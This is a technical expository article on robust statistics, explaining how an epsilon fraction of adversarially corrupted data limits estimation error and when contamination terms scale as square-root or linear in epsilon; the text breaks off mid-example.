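# How much an epsilon fraction of corrupted data must cost a learner: square-root and linear error rates

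## What epsilon-contamination is and how its damage is measured

Robust statistics studies estimation and learning when a small part of the data is wrong in ways that nobody can predict. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, of which 9,900 are genuine measurements of some quantity and 100 were supplied by a hostile party. The analyst knows roughly how many records are corrupted, but not which ones. The contamination rate, written ε, is the corrupted fraction, here 0.01. Normally, more data shrinks the error of an estimate towards zero. The question here is how much error remains if the dataset grows without limit while ε stays at 0.01.

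Suppose an analyst wants the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and has 10,000 records, 100 of them hostile. The average is useless, because a single hostile record can move it by any amount. The median is much more resistant. If all 100 hostile records lie far to the right, the median of the whole dataset falls at about the 5,000th smallest of the 9,900 honest records, roughly 0.0127 above the true mean. The ordinary sampling error of a median at this size is about 0.0125, so the attack does about as much harm as chance. With a million records, 10,000 of them hostile, the sampling error drops to 0.00125, but the shift is still 0.0127, and it would be the same with a billion records if 1% were hostile.

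So in this problem the leftover error is proportional to ε. In others it is proportional to √ε, which at 1% contamination is roughly 0.1 instead of 0.01. For many problems, the best proved bounds are not tight enough to determine which power of ε is right.

The adversary may be a real attacker or a stand-in for accidental errors. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give examples of both: biological datasets with natural outliers, and poisoning attacks, in which someone plants fake data to degrade a machine-learning model. The main reason for assuming the worst adversary is that a guarantee against it also covers accidents.

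### The contamination models

The oldest of the standard models goes back to a 1964 paper by Peter Huber on estimating the centre of a distribution. Under Huber contamination, the learner receives independent draws from the mixture

(1 − ε)D + εQ,

where D is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution the adversary likes. The adversary may only add outliers, and must fix Q before anyone draws the sample. With 10,000 records the number of outliers is random, usually between 80 and 120. Nobody can read ε off the data when Q is unrestricted, as Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, point out. It is an assumption about the adversary, and a theorem that needs ε as an input needs the analyst to guess it.

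An adversary might also delete data. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* defines subtractive contamination as sampling from D conditioned on some event of probability 1 − ε. The adversary thus censors a region or, more generally, a kind of record. Contamination in total variation allows both deletion and addition. The adversary removes an ε share of the probability mass of D and puts an equal amount wherever seems most harmful. Equivalently, the learner sees draws from some distribution within total variation distance ε of D. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

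In all these models the adversary changes the distribution and never sees the sample. Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects all n clean records after they are drawn and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary records. In classification, where a record is an input with a label and the adversary may change both, this model is also called nasty noise or bounded contamination. An adversary who can change only the labels is weaker.

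Contamination in total variation includes Huber contamination, because mixing an ε share of any distribution into D moves D by at most ε in total variation distance. Diakonikolas and Kane note that contamination in total variation is strictly stronger than Huber contamination. The strong adversary can imitate contamination in total variation by deciding record by record what to replace. The number of replacements fluctuates around εn and can slightly exceed the budget, but the relative excess vanishes as n grows. The order from weakest to strongest is therefore Huber, total variation, strong.

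Whether adding or deleting data does more damage depends on the task. Deletion is usually less harmful when estimating a mean, since the adversary can only remove values that actually occurred, but it can be more harmful when learning a whole distribution. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Ben-David and colleagues that every class of distributions learnable from clean data stays learnable under Huber contamination, and that some classes become unlearnable once an adversary may delete data.

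The choice between Huber and total variation contamination hardly affects the power of ε, because their thresholds differ only by about a factor of two. According to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the Huber adversary can make two clean distributions indistinguishable if they are about ε apart, and the total variation adversary can do so if they are 2ε apart. For deciding between two known distributions, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, showed that the sample sizes needed under Huber, subtractive and total variation contamination are comparable after rescaling ε by a constant factor. They also found that this rescaling can greatly increase the amount of data needed, since even a change in ε that is negligible relative to ε itself can raise the required sample size by a polynomial factor.

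### Adaptive and oblivious adversaries

An adaptive adversary sees the sample before choosing how to corrupt it, while an oblivious adversary must choose beforehand. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that the two are equally powerful for any one type of corruption if the learner collects a larger dataset and runs the original algorithm on a random subsample of it. The size of the larger dataset must be polynomial in the original sample size n and in the logarithm of the number of values a record can take, so the domain has to be finite or rounded to finite precision. Strong contamination is equivalent in this sense to contamination in total variation, and adaptive adding is equivalent to Huber contamination, but the theorem does not imply that adding records is as powerful as replacing them.

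A toy case from their paper shows why subsampling helps. The clean data are fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and the adversary may change half of them. The adversary looks at the sample and changes every minority value to the majority value. A small subsample is then all 0s or all 1s, with equal chance. No single oblivious strategy produces that pattern, but tossing a coin to choose between two oblivious strategies does. Their main lemma is that, after subsampling, any adaptive attack looks like a random choice among oblivious ones, at least one of which must do nearly as much damage.

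Blanc and Valiant's bound grows like n⁴, which is 10¹⁶ for an algorithm that needs 10,000 records. But it implies that, on such domains, letting the adversary see the sample does not raise the error that remains at unlimited n. In practical terms, they say, hiding a dataset from the adversary adds little robustness.

Adaptivity does matter at a given sample size. Suppose the data are uniform over an unknown subset of m possible values and the task is to estimate the subset's size. About √m records, ignoring logarithms, suffice against an oblivious deleter, and about m against an adaptive one. With √m records, the evidence is a handful of repeated values, which an adaptive adversary can see and delete. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) established a similar separation for testing the mean of a Gaussian and gave strong evidence that it disappears if the tester has to run fast.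 On infinite domains the equivalence can fail outright. Lechner and colleagues constructed a class of distributions that is learnable under Huber contamination but not, with any amount of data, against an adaptive adversary who adds points. They call their problem "somewhat contrived", and it gives no reason to think that the usual parametric problems behave this way.

### The sampling term and the contamination term

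Most error bounds in this field have two terms. The sampling term is present even with clean data and shrinks as the sample size n grows. The contamination term depends on ε and remains however large n gets. No estimator can remove it in the usual problems, because two different clean distributions can produce identical contaminated data.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, worked out both parts for the mean of a p-dimensional normal distribution with identity covariance. They analysed Tukey's median, a generalisation of the median that picks the point lying deepest inside the data from every direction. For ε below 1/5, and with high probability, its squared error is at most a constant times

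max(p/n, ε²).

They also proved that no estimator can beat this by more than a constant factor. Many papers replace the maximum with the sum p/n + ε², which is at most twice as large.

With p = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.0001. This matches the median example, where the attack and chance contributed equally to the error, except that the error is now squared. In 100 dimensions, with the same n and ε, the sampling term is 0.01, a hundred times the contamination term, and it hides the attack's effect until n reaches about a million. An estimator can therefore look immune to contamination in a small experiment only because the sampling error is so large.

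A contamination term can also be large because the estimator is poor. Estimating each coordinate by its own median gives a worst-case squared error of order p·max(1/n, ε²), by a lower bound in the same paper and the one-dimensional result applied to each coordinate. The contamination term is still proportional to ε², but it is multiplied by the dimension p. With p = 100 and ε = 0.01, the error that remains as n grows is 0.01 instead of 0.0001, up to constants.

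The split also explains why more data can increase the error. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) let each record have its own known probability of corruption. They proved that, up to constants, the best way to estimate the mean of a bounded distribution is to choose a threshold t and keep only the N(t) records whose probability of corruption is at most t, which gives a squared error of order 1/N(t) + t². With 10,000 records at 1% and a further million at 10%, this formula gives 0.0002 if only the cleaner records are kept and 0.01, fifty times as much, if all of them are used.

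### Four ways to measure the error

When the target is a vector such as a mean, the natural measure is *parameter distance*, the Euclidean length of the difference between the estimate and the truth. If the coordinates have very different spreads, authors often rescale this difference by the clean covariance first, which gives the Mahalanobis distance.

*Squared prediction error* measures the damage in regression. If the clean response to a feature vector x is xᵀβ plus noise, and the learner outputs coefficients b, the error is the average of (xᵀb − xᵀβ)² over clean feature vectors. It equals the learner's mean squared error on clean data minus the noise variance, which no predictor can remove.

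*Misclassification probability* is the chance that a learned classifier mislabels a fresh clean example. The related agnostic model scores a classifier on all the data, including corrupted examples, so the two scores can differ by as much as ε. That difference is small compared with a bound of √ε, but it is as large as the whole contamination term in a bound of ε.

In policy learning, the data record actions and rewards, and the learner must produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The measure is the *suboptimality gap*, the expected reward of a comparison policy minus that of the learned policy.

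Only the squared prediction error is squared by definition, but papers on parameter estimation often state squared distances too, which leads to false comparisons. If a squared error is at most Cε, the error itself is at most √C·√ε, so a bound that looks linear is a square-root rate. Chen and colleagues describe an example in their 2015 paper. Classical robust tests due to Le Cam and Birgé allow for all distributions within some Hellinger distance, which is computed from square roots of densities. To cover every Huber contamination of a distribution, that distance must be √(2ε). The resulting estimators have a contamination term of ε in squared loss, where ε² is optimal. Without the square, that is √ε against ε, or 0.1 against 0.01 for the dataset with 100 hostile records. Conversely, a regression bound of ε² in squared prediction error and a mean-estimation bound of ε in distance look different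 but are both linear rates.

These are the sizes involved, with all constants set to 1:

| ε | ε^(3/4) | √ε | ε^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The relative gaps between these rates widen as ε falls, so the exponent matters most when the data are nearly clean. Suppose a task can tolerate an error of 0.01. At the linear rate, a dataset of 10,000 records can contain 100 corrupted ones. At ε^(3/4) it can contain 21, and at √ε it can contain one. At ε^(1/4), only one record in a hundred million can be corrupted.

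Constants can reverse the ranking at realistic contamination rates, since a bound of 50ε is worse than √ε whenever ε exceeds 0.0004. Some proved bounds also have a far smaller power of ε than any in the table. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first fully polynomial-time algorithm for learning linear threshold rules on uniformly random binary inputs under contamination. The algorithm's misclassification probability is ε to some constant power, plus a term that more data and computing time can make arbitrarily small. For corrupted labels alone, the power in the proof is 1/25. At ε = 0.01 this gives 0.83, worse than tossing a coin, though the researchers think the constant may be improvable.

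## The limit set by distributions that cannot be told apart

To show that some error is unavoidable, a proof must show that no possible estimator can avoid it. The standard proof uses only two clean distributions. If the adversary can make both yield the same data, no estimator can be right about both.

### Two clean distributions, one dataset

Suppose a learner wants to estimate a coin's probability of heads, and ε is 0.01. If the coin is fair and the adversary adds only heads, the share of heads in the data is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.5101 and the adversary adds only tails, the share is 0.99 × 0.5101, which is also 0.505. Even a billion flips would only make the estimate of this share more precise, and would not help the learner tell which coin it was. The learner can minimize the larger of the two possible errors by answering 0.50505, which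 is wrong by about 0.005 either way.

Chen and colleagues (2017) proved the general version under Huber contamination. Let P₁ and P₂ be clean distributions with densities p₁ and p₂ and total variation distance T = ε/(1 − ε).

1. If the clean distribution is P₁, the adversary puts outliers only where p₂ is larger than p₁, with density (p₂ − p₁)/T. This is a proper density, because the total excess of p₂ over p₁ equals T.
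2. If the clean distribution is P₂, the adversary puts outliers only where p₁ is larger than p₂, with density (p₁ − p₂)/T.
3. Since ε/T = 1 − ε, the contaminated density is (1 − ε)·max(p₁, p₂) in both cases. The learner receives draws from the same distribution whether the clean data come from P₁ or P₂.
4. Whatever the learner answers, its distances from the two true values add up to at least the distance between those values. So for every possible dataset, the answer is wrong by at least half that distance for P₁ or for P₂. It follows that every estimator makes an error of this size with probability at least 1/2 under P₁ or under P₂.

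The argument does not depend on the sample size, so more data cannot help. If the two distributions are closer than ε/(1 − ε), the adversary needs fewer outliers and can draw the remaining corrupted points from the clean distribution.

An adversary who may also delete records can merge pairs up to 2ε apart, but beyond that the data do settle the matter. In their 2015 paper, Chen and colleagues analysed a simple test, the Scheffé estimate, that decides between P₁ and P₂ from a single count. Let A be the set of values where p₁ is larger than p₂. The probabilities of A under P₁ and P₂ differ by exactly T, and the test picks the distribution whose probability is closer to the share of records that fall in A. Contamination moves that share by at most ε, which is too little to carry it past the midpoint if T is more than 2ε. The probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at most

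4·exp(−n(T − 2ε)²/2).

For ε = 0.01 and T = 0.05, this is 0.044 with 10,000 records and 0.0005 with 20,000.

### The modulus of continuity

The adversary's best choice is the pair of distributions whose targets lie furthest apart. The modulus of continuity is the size of that difference:

ω(ε) = the largest L(θ₁, θ₂) over all permitted P₁ and P₂ with total variation distance at most ε/(1 − ε).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the true values of the target under P₁ and P₂, and L measures the error, for example as the distance between θ₁ and θ₂. "Permitted" means consistent with the learner's assumptions about the clean data. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Donoho and Liu.

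Their theorem combines the modulus with the limit for clean data. Suppose that without contamination no estimator can guarantee an error below M(0). Then under Huber contamination no estimator can guarantee an error below a constant times

max(M(0), ω(ε)).

This limit holds for any class of clean distributions, provided that the adversary may choose any outliers and that L behaves roughly like a distance. If L is a squared error, ω(ε) is also measured as a squared error. For the mean of a normal distribution, ω(ε) is then of order ε², which gives the contamination term in the rate max(p/n, ε²).

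The modulus also shows when a linear rate has a large constant. Suppose the learner is estimating the main direction of variation in normally distributed data, and the variance in that direction exceeds the variance in all others by λ. A small rotation of the direction changes the distribution by about λ times the angle, so the adversary can hide a rotation of about ε/λ. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden rotation is about 0.1 radians, or six degrees.

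This argument bounds the error from below, but showing that some estimator reaches ω(ε) requires a separate proof. Chen and colleagues gave one in 2015 for errors that are equivalent, up to constants, to the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. Their proof requires the class to be totally bounded, meaning that for any precision δ, a finite list of candidate distributions comes within δ of every member. The estimator runs the Scheffé test on every pair of candidates and returns the one that wins most often. Contamination contributes a term of order ε to the error bound, or ε² for the squared distance, which matches the lower bound. The estimator can be run without knowing ε, but comparing every pair is impractical when the list is long.

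They left the general question open for other error measures, and the power of ε can change. In *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, Liu and Gao (2018) studied estimating a density at a single point. They proved that under Huber contamination the best squared error has a contamination term of ε^(2β/(β+1)), where β measures the smoothness of the clean density. For β = 1, roughly a density with bounded slope, this term contributes √ε to the unsquared error.

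The modulus explains this exponent. The adversary can hide a bump that contains about ε of the probability mass. If the slope is bounded, a bump of height h is about h wide and has a mass of about h². Setting h² = ε gives a height of √ε. Smoother densities allow only wider and flatter bumps, so the exponent rises towards 1. Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on smoothness in a model with normal noise. They measured the error in a whole function at its worst point, and the unsquared rate was ε^(2β/(2β+1)).

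Liu and Gao also showed that if the outliers must themselves have a smooth density, the unsquared contamination term is at most of order ε, however smooth the clean density is. They showed that if the outliers can be arbitrary, a learner who knows neither ε nor β cannot attain any guarantee of this form.

### The mean of one variable

For a mean, the modulus usually comes down to how much an ε share of the probability mass can contribute.

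Suppose the learner assumes only that the variance is at most σ². Compare a distribution that always yields 0 with a "spiked" distribution that yields σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The total variation distance between them is ε. The spiked distribution has variance (1 − ε)σ², so the assumption permits it, and its mean is

ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε.

At ε = 0.01, the spike is at 10σ and the means differ by 0.1σ. Suppose 99.01% of the values in a dataset are 0 and 0.99% are 10σ. The clean data might be all zeros and the adversary added the large values, or the large values might be genuine and the adversary added some zeros. A learner who discards the large values is off by 0.1σ if they were genuine, and one who keeps them is off by about 0.1σ if they were fake.

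No other pair gives the adversary a much larger gap between the means. Two distributions at total variation distance t share all but a fraction t of their mass, so their means can differ only through that fraction. A part of a distribution with mass t cannot lie further than σ/√t from the mean on average, or the variance would exceed σ². It therefore moves the mean by at most σ√t. Adding the contributions from both distributions gives a difference of at most 2σ√t/(1 − t), which is σ√ε up to a constant.

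When the tails are lighter, the spike must lie closer to the mean. Under a moment condition of order k, the average k-th power of the absolute deviation from the mean is at most σ^k. A spike of mass ε can then lie at a distance of about σε^(−1/k) from the mean, and it contributes about σε^(1−1/k) to the mean. For ε = 0.01, the distance is 10σ when k = 2 and 3.2σ when k = 4. The exponent 1 − 1/k approaches 1 as k grows. It is below 1/2 when k is between 1 and 2, where the variance may be infinite. For example, k = 4/3 gives a limit of order ε^(1/4).

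Sub-Gaussian tails decay at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. A sub-Gaussian distribution can still place probability ε at a distance of about σ√(2·log(1/ε)) from its mean, which is 3σ for ε = 0.01 and 4.3σ for ε = 0.0001. Multiplying this distance by ε gives a limit of order σε√(log(1/ε)), which is almost linear in ε.

The logarithm disappears if the learner knows that the clean data are exactly normal. A normal distribution with extra mass in its right tail is no longer normal, so the adversary cannot pass that mass off as clean data. The adversary can only imitate a normal distribution with a different mean. Shifting the mean by δσ changes the distribution by about 0.4δ in total variation distance, so the adversary can hide a shift of about 2.5εσ.

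The unavoidable error is half the largest hidden shift, or 0.0127σ at ε = 0.01. The median moved by the same amount in the earlier example with 100 hostile records, because both the median's shift and half the largest hidden shift, in units of σ, equal the s that solves (1 − ε)Φ(s) = 1/2. Here Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. With unlimited data under Huber contamination, therefore, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

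If all values lie between 0 and 1, the spike can be no further out than 1, and the limit is of order ε. The ordinary average is good enough in this case, because replacing an ε share of the records changes it by at most ε.

These are the limits for the error, not the squared error, with constants set to 1:

| Assumption on the clean data | Limit | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment condition of order 4/3 | σε^(1/4) | 0.32σ | 0.1σ |
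| Variance at most σ² | σ√ε | 0.1σ | 0.01σ |
| Moment condition of order 4 | σε^(3/4) | 0.032σ | 0.001σ |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | σε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.021σ | 0.0003σ |
| Normal distribution | σε | 0.01σ | 0.0001σ |
| Values in [0, 1] | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The linear rate for bounded values can be weaker than the square-root rate when the range is wide. If the values span a range R, the spike is at R or σ/√ε, whichever is smaller. When the range is 100 standard deviations and ε is 0.01, the bound Rε equals σ, which is ten times worse than what the variance alone guarantees. For this range, knowing R helps only when ε is below 0.0001.

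Whether a square-root bound is loose therefore depends on the class of distributions. If the data are assumed only to have variance at most σ², no estimator can improve on an error of σ√ε by more than a constant factor. The same bound is far too large for normal data, where the limit is linear in ε.

A gap between published upper and lower bounds is easy to misread when the bounds were proved for different classes of distributions. An upper bound for a large class applies to every smaller class inside it, and a lower bound for a small class applies to every larger class that contains it. An upper bound of σ√ε and a lower bound of σε for the same task can therefore both be correct, and differ only because the two theorems make different assumptions about tails. Similarly, in policy learning, a lower bound proved using a spike in the rewards holds for heavy-tailed rewards but need not hold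 for bounded ones.

The class also determines how many bad records a dataset can contain before they matter. Chen and colleagues define a critical contamination rate, the largest ε for which ω(ε) does not exceed the clean-data limit. The sampling error of a mean is about σ/√n, so in a dataset of a million records, the critical number of bad records is about 1,000 for normal data, 100 under a fourth-moment condition, and one if the learner assumes only a bounded variance.

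### Trimmed means attain the limits

In one dimension, the trimmed mean, a very old estimator, reaches every limit in the table up to a constant. It drops a chosen share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019, *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation*).

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 records are corrupted and that the clean variance is at most σ². The analyst removes the 200 largest and the 200 smallest values. At most 100 of the 200 largest are corrupted, so at least 100 clean records lie at or above every value that survives. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, and here it implies that the top 1% of the clean data starts no more than about 10σ above the mean. The same holds below the mean, so any corrupted record that survives is within about 10σ of the true mean, no further out than the spike in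 the lower bound. 100 such records can shift the average by about 0.1σ.

Trimming also adds error, because it may discard as many as 400 honest records, or 4% of the data, and these can contribute up to σ√0.04 = 0.2σ to the mean. Apart from sampling error, the total error is about 0.3σ. This is about six times the 0.05σ that the two-distribution argument proves unavoidable, but both scale with the same power of ε.

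The same steps work for the other tail assumptions except normality, with 10σ replaced by the position of the spike in each case. For normal data, if the analyst trims only a 2ε fraction of the records from each end, corrupted records can remain a few σ from the centre, and the factor √(log(1/ε)) returns. Trimming a fixed share, such as a quarter from each end, removes this factor. Every remaining record is then close to the centre, and because the normal distribution is symmetric, the clean records lost on the left balance those lost on the right.

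Heavy trimming would be a mistake on skewed data, because the mean of the middle half of the distribution can be far from the true mean, and this bias does not shrink with ε. The right amount of trimming depends on what the analyst is willing to assume, and light trimming also requires an upper bound on ε.

The trimmed mean is a classical tool of robust statistics, but its finite-sample theory is new. Lugosi and Mendelson credit Oliveira and Orenstein with a recent proof that its error on clean data has sub-Gaussian tails, and work continues in papers such as *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025). Lugosi and Mendelson also extended trimming to vectors. The two-distribution argument allows the learner unlimited computing time, so it does not establish what fast algorithms can achieve in many dimensions.

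### When almost half the data are corrupted

All these rates are for small ε. At ε = 1/2, the threshold ε/(1 − ε) reaches 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so an adversary who controls half the data can make any two clean distributions look alike. Beyond this breakdown point, the learner can at best hope for a short list of candidates that includes a good one, which is called list-decodable learning.

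For normal data in one dimension, the unavoidable error is approximately 1.25εσ when ε is small, but this linear approximation becomes less accurate as ε grows. The equation for the median's shift gives the exact values. At 10% contamination, the approximation is 0.125σ and the exact value is 0.14σ. At 25%, they are 0.31σ and 0.43σ. At 49%, the exact value is 2.06σ, more than three times the approximation of 0.61σ.

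Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, worked out the rate for every ε below 1/2, under strong contamination and in any dimension p. If each coordinate is normal with known variance σ² and independent of the others, the best worst-case squared error is, up to constants,

σ² · max( p/(n(1 − 2ε)), ε²·log(e/(1 − 2ε)) ).

If ε stays a fixed distance below 1/2, the factors involving 1 − 2ε are bounded by constants, and the formula reduces to the usual σ²·max(p/n, ε²).

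The logarithm comes from the two-distribution argument. A strong adversary can make two normal distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is just under 2ε, meaning they share slightly more than 1 − 2ε of their mass. (The distance must fall short of 2ε by a constant divided by √n, because the number of records that need replacing is random, while the number the adversary may replace is fixed.) As ε approaches 1/2, the required overlap becomes tiny, but normal tails are so thin that the two means must still be fairly close. The distance between them grows only like the square root of log(1/(1 − 2ε)). With constants set to 1, the unsquared contamination term is 1.09σ at ε = 0.49 and only 1.54σ at ε = 0.4999.

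The sampling term gets worse much faster. Peng and Neykov proved that an adversary who controls k of n records can make the problem at least as hard, up to a factor of two in the squared error, as one with n − 2k clean records. For example, an adversary who controls 49% of 10,000 records can make the problem at least as hard, up to that factor, as one with 200 clean records. Roughly, the adversary forges k records that support a false value of the mean as strongly as k honest records support the true one, and the two groups cancel.

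Heavy tails make the contamination term itself grow faster near one half. If the learner assumes only a variance of at most σ², the adversary can give the spike a mass of ε/(1 − ε), the full threshold. Moving it as far out as the variance allows then puts the mean of the spiked distribution at

σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)).

This is 0.101σ at ε = 0.01, almost the same as σ√ε, but nearly 5σ at ε = 0.49, seven times σ√ε. Peng and Neykov leave the full behaviour near the breakdown point under heavier-tailed noise as an open problem.

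## How a square root enters an upper bound

A published theorem may have a contamination term of √ε because an adversary can force an error that large, as in mean estimation when the learner assumes only bounded variance. The term may also come from a proof step that is loose for the data in question. The theorem's statement looks the same in both cases, so it helps to know which proof steps produce a square root.

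### Cauchy-Schwarz and Hölder

Let X be a variable with mean μ and variance at most σ², and let A be an event of probability ε, for example that the adversary deletes the record. The contribution of A to the mean is the average of (X − μ)·1_A, where 1_A is 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-squares:

|E[(X − μ)·1_A]| ≤ √E[(X − μ)²] · √E[1_A²] ≤ σ√ε.

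The average of 1_A is only ε, but its root-mean-square is √ε, and that is where the square root comes from.

Hölder's inequality generalises this. Under a moment condition of order k, it gives

|E[(X − μ)·1_A]| ≤ σε^(1−1/k),

and k = 2 is the Cauchy-Schwarz case. Both inequalities are exact when X − μ has the same size everywhere on A and is zero elsewhere. That is essentially the spiked distribution from the lower bound for the mean. So there is a simple test for a √ε that comes from this step: do the assumptions permit a variable that sits at its mean except with probability ε, when it jumps about σ/√ε away? If they do, no cleverer proof will remove the square root.

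Cauchy-Schwarz is loose for normal data. For a standard normal variable and ε = 0.01, the top 1% of values contribute 0.027 to the mean, the most that any event of probability 0.01 can contribute. Cauchy-Schwarz gives a bound of 0.1, Hölder with the fourth moment gives 0.042, and Hölder with the tenth moment gives 0.031. Using still higher moments does not help, because the kth moment of a normal variable grows with k. The best k is about 2·log(1/ε), which yields a bound of order ε√(log(1/ε)), the limit for sub-Gaussian tails. At ε = 0.0001 the true contribution is 0.0004 and Cauchy-Schwarz still gives 0.01, so a proof that uses only the variance overstates the damage 25-fold.

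The inequality can also control the corrupted records, even though the learner assumes nothing about them. A set of lecture notes, the University of Washington's *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025), applies it once to the clean records that the adversary removed and once to the outliers. If the clean records have variance at most C in every direction, and the corrupted dataset has variance at most V in every direction, then the average of the whole dataset differs from the clean average by at most

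(√(2Cε) + √(εV))/(1 − ε).

For C = V = σ² and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.24σ. An adversary who wants a larger shift must increase V. To move the average by 0.5σ with 1% of the records, the outliers must lie about 50σ out on average, which adds about 25σ² to the variance. The learner can compute V, so it can detect a harmful attack of this kind.

Proofs about larger problems often use a robust mean estimator and take on its exponent. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a method that learns the value of actions from a stream of experience. It uses a trimmed mean of M records, whose error is at most a constant times σ(√ε + √(log(8/δ)/M)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The √ε is unavoidable if only the variance is bounded, but it can be avoided if the values lie in a fixed interval. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*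 (2024) also obtains a √ε term by inserting an existing algorithm's guarantee into a more general theorem. An exponent obtained this way is evidence only about the tool used in the proof, and the larger problem may allow a better one.

### Resilience

Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the effect of one event on a mean. To build an estimator from this bound, the learner needs a property of the clean data that holds whatever the adversary does. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) proposes one. A set of points is (ρ, ε)-resilient if deleting any ε fraction of them moves the mean by at most ρ.

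Resilience is a condition on the tails. The mean of the whole set is a weighted average of the means of the deleted points and the remaining points. If the mean of the deleted points is a distance D from the overall mean, the mean of the remaining points is therefore εD/(1 − ε) away in the opposite direction. For ρ = 0.1σ and ε = 0.01, resilience means that no 1% of the points has a mean more than 9.9σ from the overall mean. This is almost exactly where the spike sits under a variance bound.

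A learner with unlimited computing time needs only resilience. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are corrupted, and the 9,900 clean ones have variance at most σ² in every direction. By Cauchy-Schwarz, deleting any 100 clean records moves the mean of the clean data by at most ρ = 0.101σ.

1. The learner searches for any set of 9,900 records with this property, and outputs its mean. The search must succeed, because the clean set qualifies.
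2. The set it finds and the clean set each omit 100 records, so they share at least 9,800.
3. The shared records are the clean set with at most 100 records deleted, so their mean is within ρ of the clean mean.
4. They are also the learner's set with at most 100 deleted, so their mean is within ρ of the learner's answer.
5. The answer is therefore within 2ρ, or about 0.2σ, of the clean mean.

The learner does not need to identify the corrupted records. The chosen set may contain all 100 of them, but in a resilient set they cannot add much error. The argument also does not depend on the number of dimensions. However, searching for such a set is impractical because there are about 10²⁴² sets to try.

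In high dimensions, this square-root bound can be much smaller than the linear bound for data of bounded range. The linear bound is of order εR, where R is the diameter of the clean points, and Steinhardt and colleagues note that R usually grows with the dimension. For example, if the clean points are uniformly random corners of a cube with side 1 in 10,000 dimensions, R can be as large as 100. With ε = 0.01, εR is then 1, while the standard deviation in any direction is only 0.5 and the resilience argument gives a bound of 0.1.

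*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) extends the same argument to distributions by applying it to the part shared by two resilient distributions at total variation distance at most 2ε. This bounds the modulus of continuity by 2ρ, where ρ now refers to deletions of a 2ε fraction. The paper's estimator picks the permitted distribution closest to the data. Because a continuous distribution is at total variation distance 1 from any finite sample, the estimator measures closeness by comparing only the probabilities of half-spaces.

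For classes that assume only a moment or tail condition, the resilience bound matches the unavoidable error up to a constant. With k bounded moments, both are of order σε^(1−1/k). Steinhardt and colleagues proved that a learner can attain this rate in d dimensions with a number of records that grows like d^1.5, and Zhu and colleagues reduced this to nearly linear growth for data with identity covariance. For exactly normal data, the resilience bound is larger than the unavoidable error because it uses only the tails and ignores the rest of the distribution's shape. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.054σ and the unavoidable error is 0.0127σ, and the ratio between them grows like √(log(1/ε)) as ε falls.

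In regression, a better analysis did change the exponent. Suppose the noise has k bounded moments, and the k-th moment of every combination of features is bounded in terms of its variance. According to Zhu and colleagues, Klivans and colleagues (2018) obtained a squared prediction error of order ε^(1−2/k) under these conditions. Zhu and colleagues proved ε^(2−4/k), which is optimal for this class, and ε^(2−2/k) if the noise is independent of the features. With k = 4, the squared error falls from √ε to ε, and then to ε^(3/2) with independent noise. The corresponding unsquared errors are ε^(1/4), √ε and ε^(3/4).

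A heuristic calculation with one feature x of variance 1 and noise z gives all three exponents. The squared noise has k/2 bounded moments, so by Hölder's inequality an ε fraction of the data can change the average loss by about ε^(1−2/k). A proof that uses only this bound gets the weakest of the three rates. A better rate comes from the fitted coefficient, which depends on the average of x·z. That product also has k/2 bounded moments, so the coefficient moves by about ε^(1−2/k), and the squared prediction error is the square of this, about ε^(2−4/k). If x and z are independent, the product has k bounded moments, so the coefficient moves by only about ε^(1−1/k) and the squared prediction error is about ε^(2−2/k).

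The difference in running time does not explain the gap, at least for k = 4. The algorithm of Klivans and colleagues runs in polynomial time and the estimator of Zhu and colleagues does not, but Bakshi and Prasad (2020) reached a squared error of order ε with a fast algorithm. Their algorithm needs a number of records that grows roughly like d².

### From squared to absolute error

Theorems about regression usually bound the average squared error, while the person who uses the predictions may care about the average absolute error. The usual conversion is Cauchy-Schwarz once more:

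E|e| ≤ √E[e²].

If the average squared error is of order ε, this gives √ε for the average absolute error. The true figure can be much smaller.

Suppose all responses lie between 0 and 1, and one feature direction appears in only 1% of the data. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε = 0.01 of the data corrupts every record in that direction. The learner's predictions can then be wrong by 1 in that direction but are right elsewhere. The table compares this learner with a predictor that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere.

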